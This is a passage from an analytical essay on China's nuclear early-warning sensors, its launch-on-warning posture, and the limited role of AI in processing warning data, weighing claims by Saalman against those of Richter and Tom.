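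The later evidence makes the contrast between the two countries look smaller than Saalman's claim suggests. Chinese engineers seem to treat false alarms as a problem they can solve with better equipment. This does not contradict Saalman outright, because she never claimed that Chinese planners ignore false positives. She told Gady that they recognise the danger, especially if false information got into their systems. She thought this partly explained China's interest in quantum encryption, which protects data travelling between sensors and headquarters. Encryption would not help if the sensor itself mistook sunlight for a missile.

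Richter and Tom think Beijing prefers such technical solutions to political rules because rules would slow the response. They may be right, but the evidence is mostly an absence of public discussion, and China would keep its launch rules secret whatever they were. Richter and Tom accept that no outsider can be very confident. They would change their assessment if they saw evidence that the fused verdict only advises officers, who still check each sensor separately, or if Chinese leaders discussed false alarms more openly.

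### China's warning and launch posture in 2026

The belief that China's early warning is weak has become less accurate since 2018, at least for ballistic missiles, if the US Defense Department's December 2025 assessment of China's radars and infrared satellites is right. In her 2026 report, Saalman relies largely on a 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, which describes several layers of sensors. These include early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and radars designed to find stealthy aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. China was still developing some of this equipment, according to the study. Saalman also lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that have integrated AI.

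In a nuclear war, according to the same study, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that run conventional campaigns and "ensuring swift launch capabilities". This would help China to launch on warning, but it would help just as much after an attack had landed, when some of those headquarters might have been destroyed. A short chain of command is weak evidence for either posture. The new silos are stronger evidence, because the missiles in them cannot be hidden.

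Richter's earlier survey for the Jamestown Foundation found that China's move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data. Chinese experts still disagree about how vulnerable AI would make the warning system. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to let a machine order retaliation.

The stealthy strike central to Saalman's claim seems to play little part in this posture. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and do not follow a predictable path, so it is harder to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor. Chinese military researchers study how to detect these weapons, but Richter and Tom found that their stated aim is to shoot them down. Most of the writing Richter and Tom reviewed treats stealthy weapons as a problem for air defence, though one Chinese expert argued in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a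 Tomahawk cruise missile in flight is carrying a nuclear warhead, and that this might push countries to consider using nuclear weapons first.
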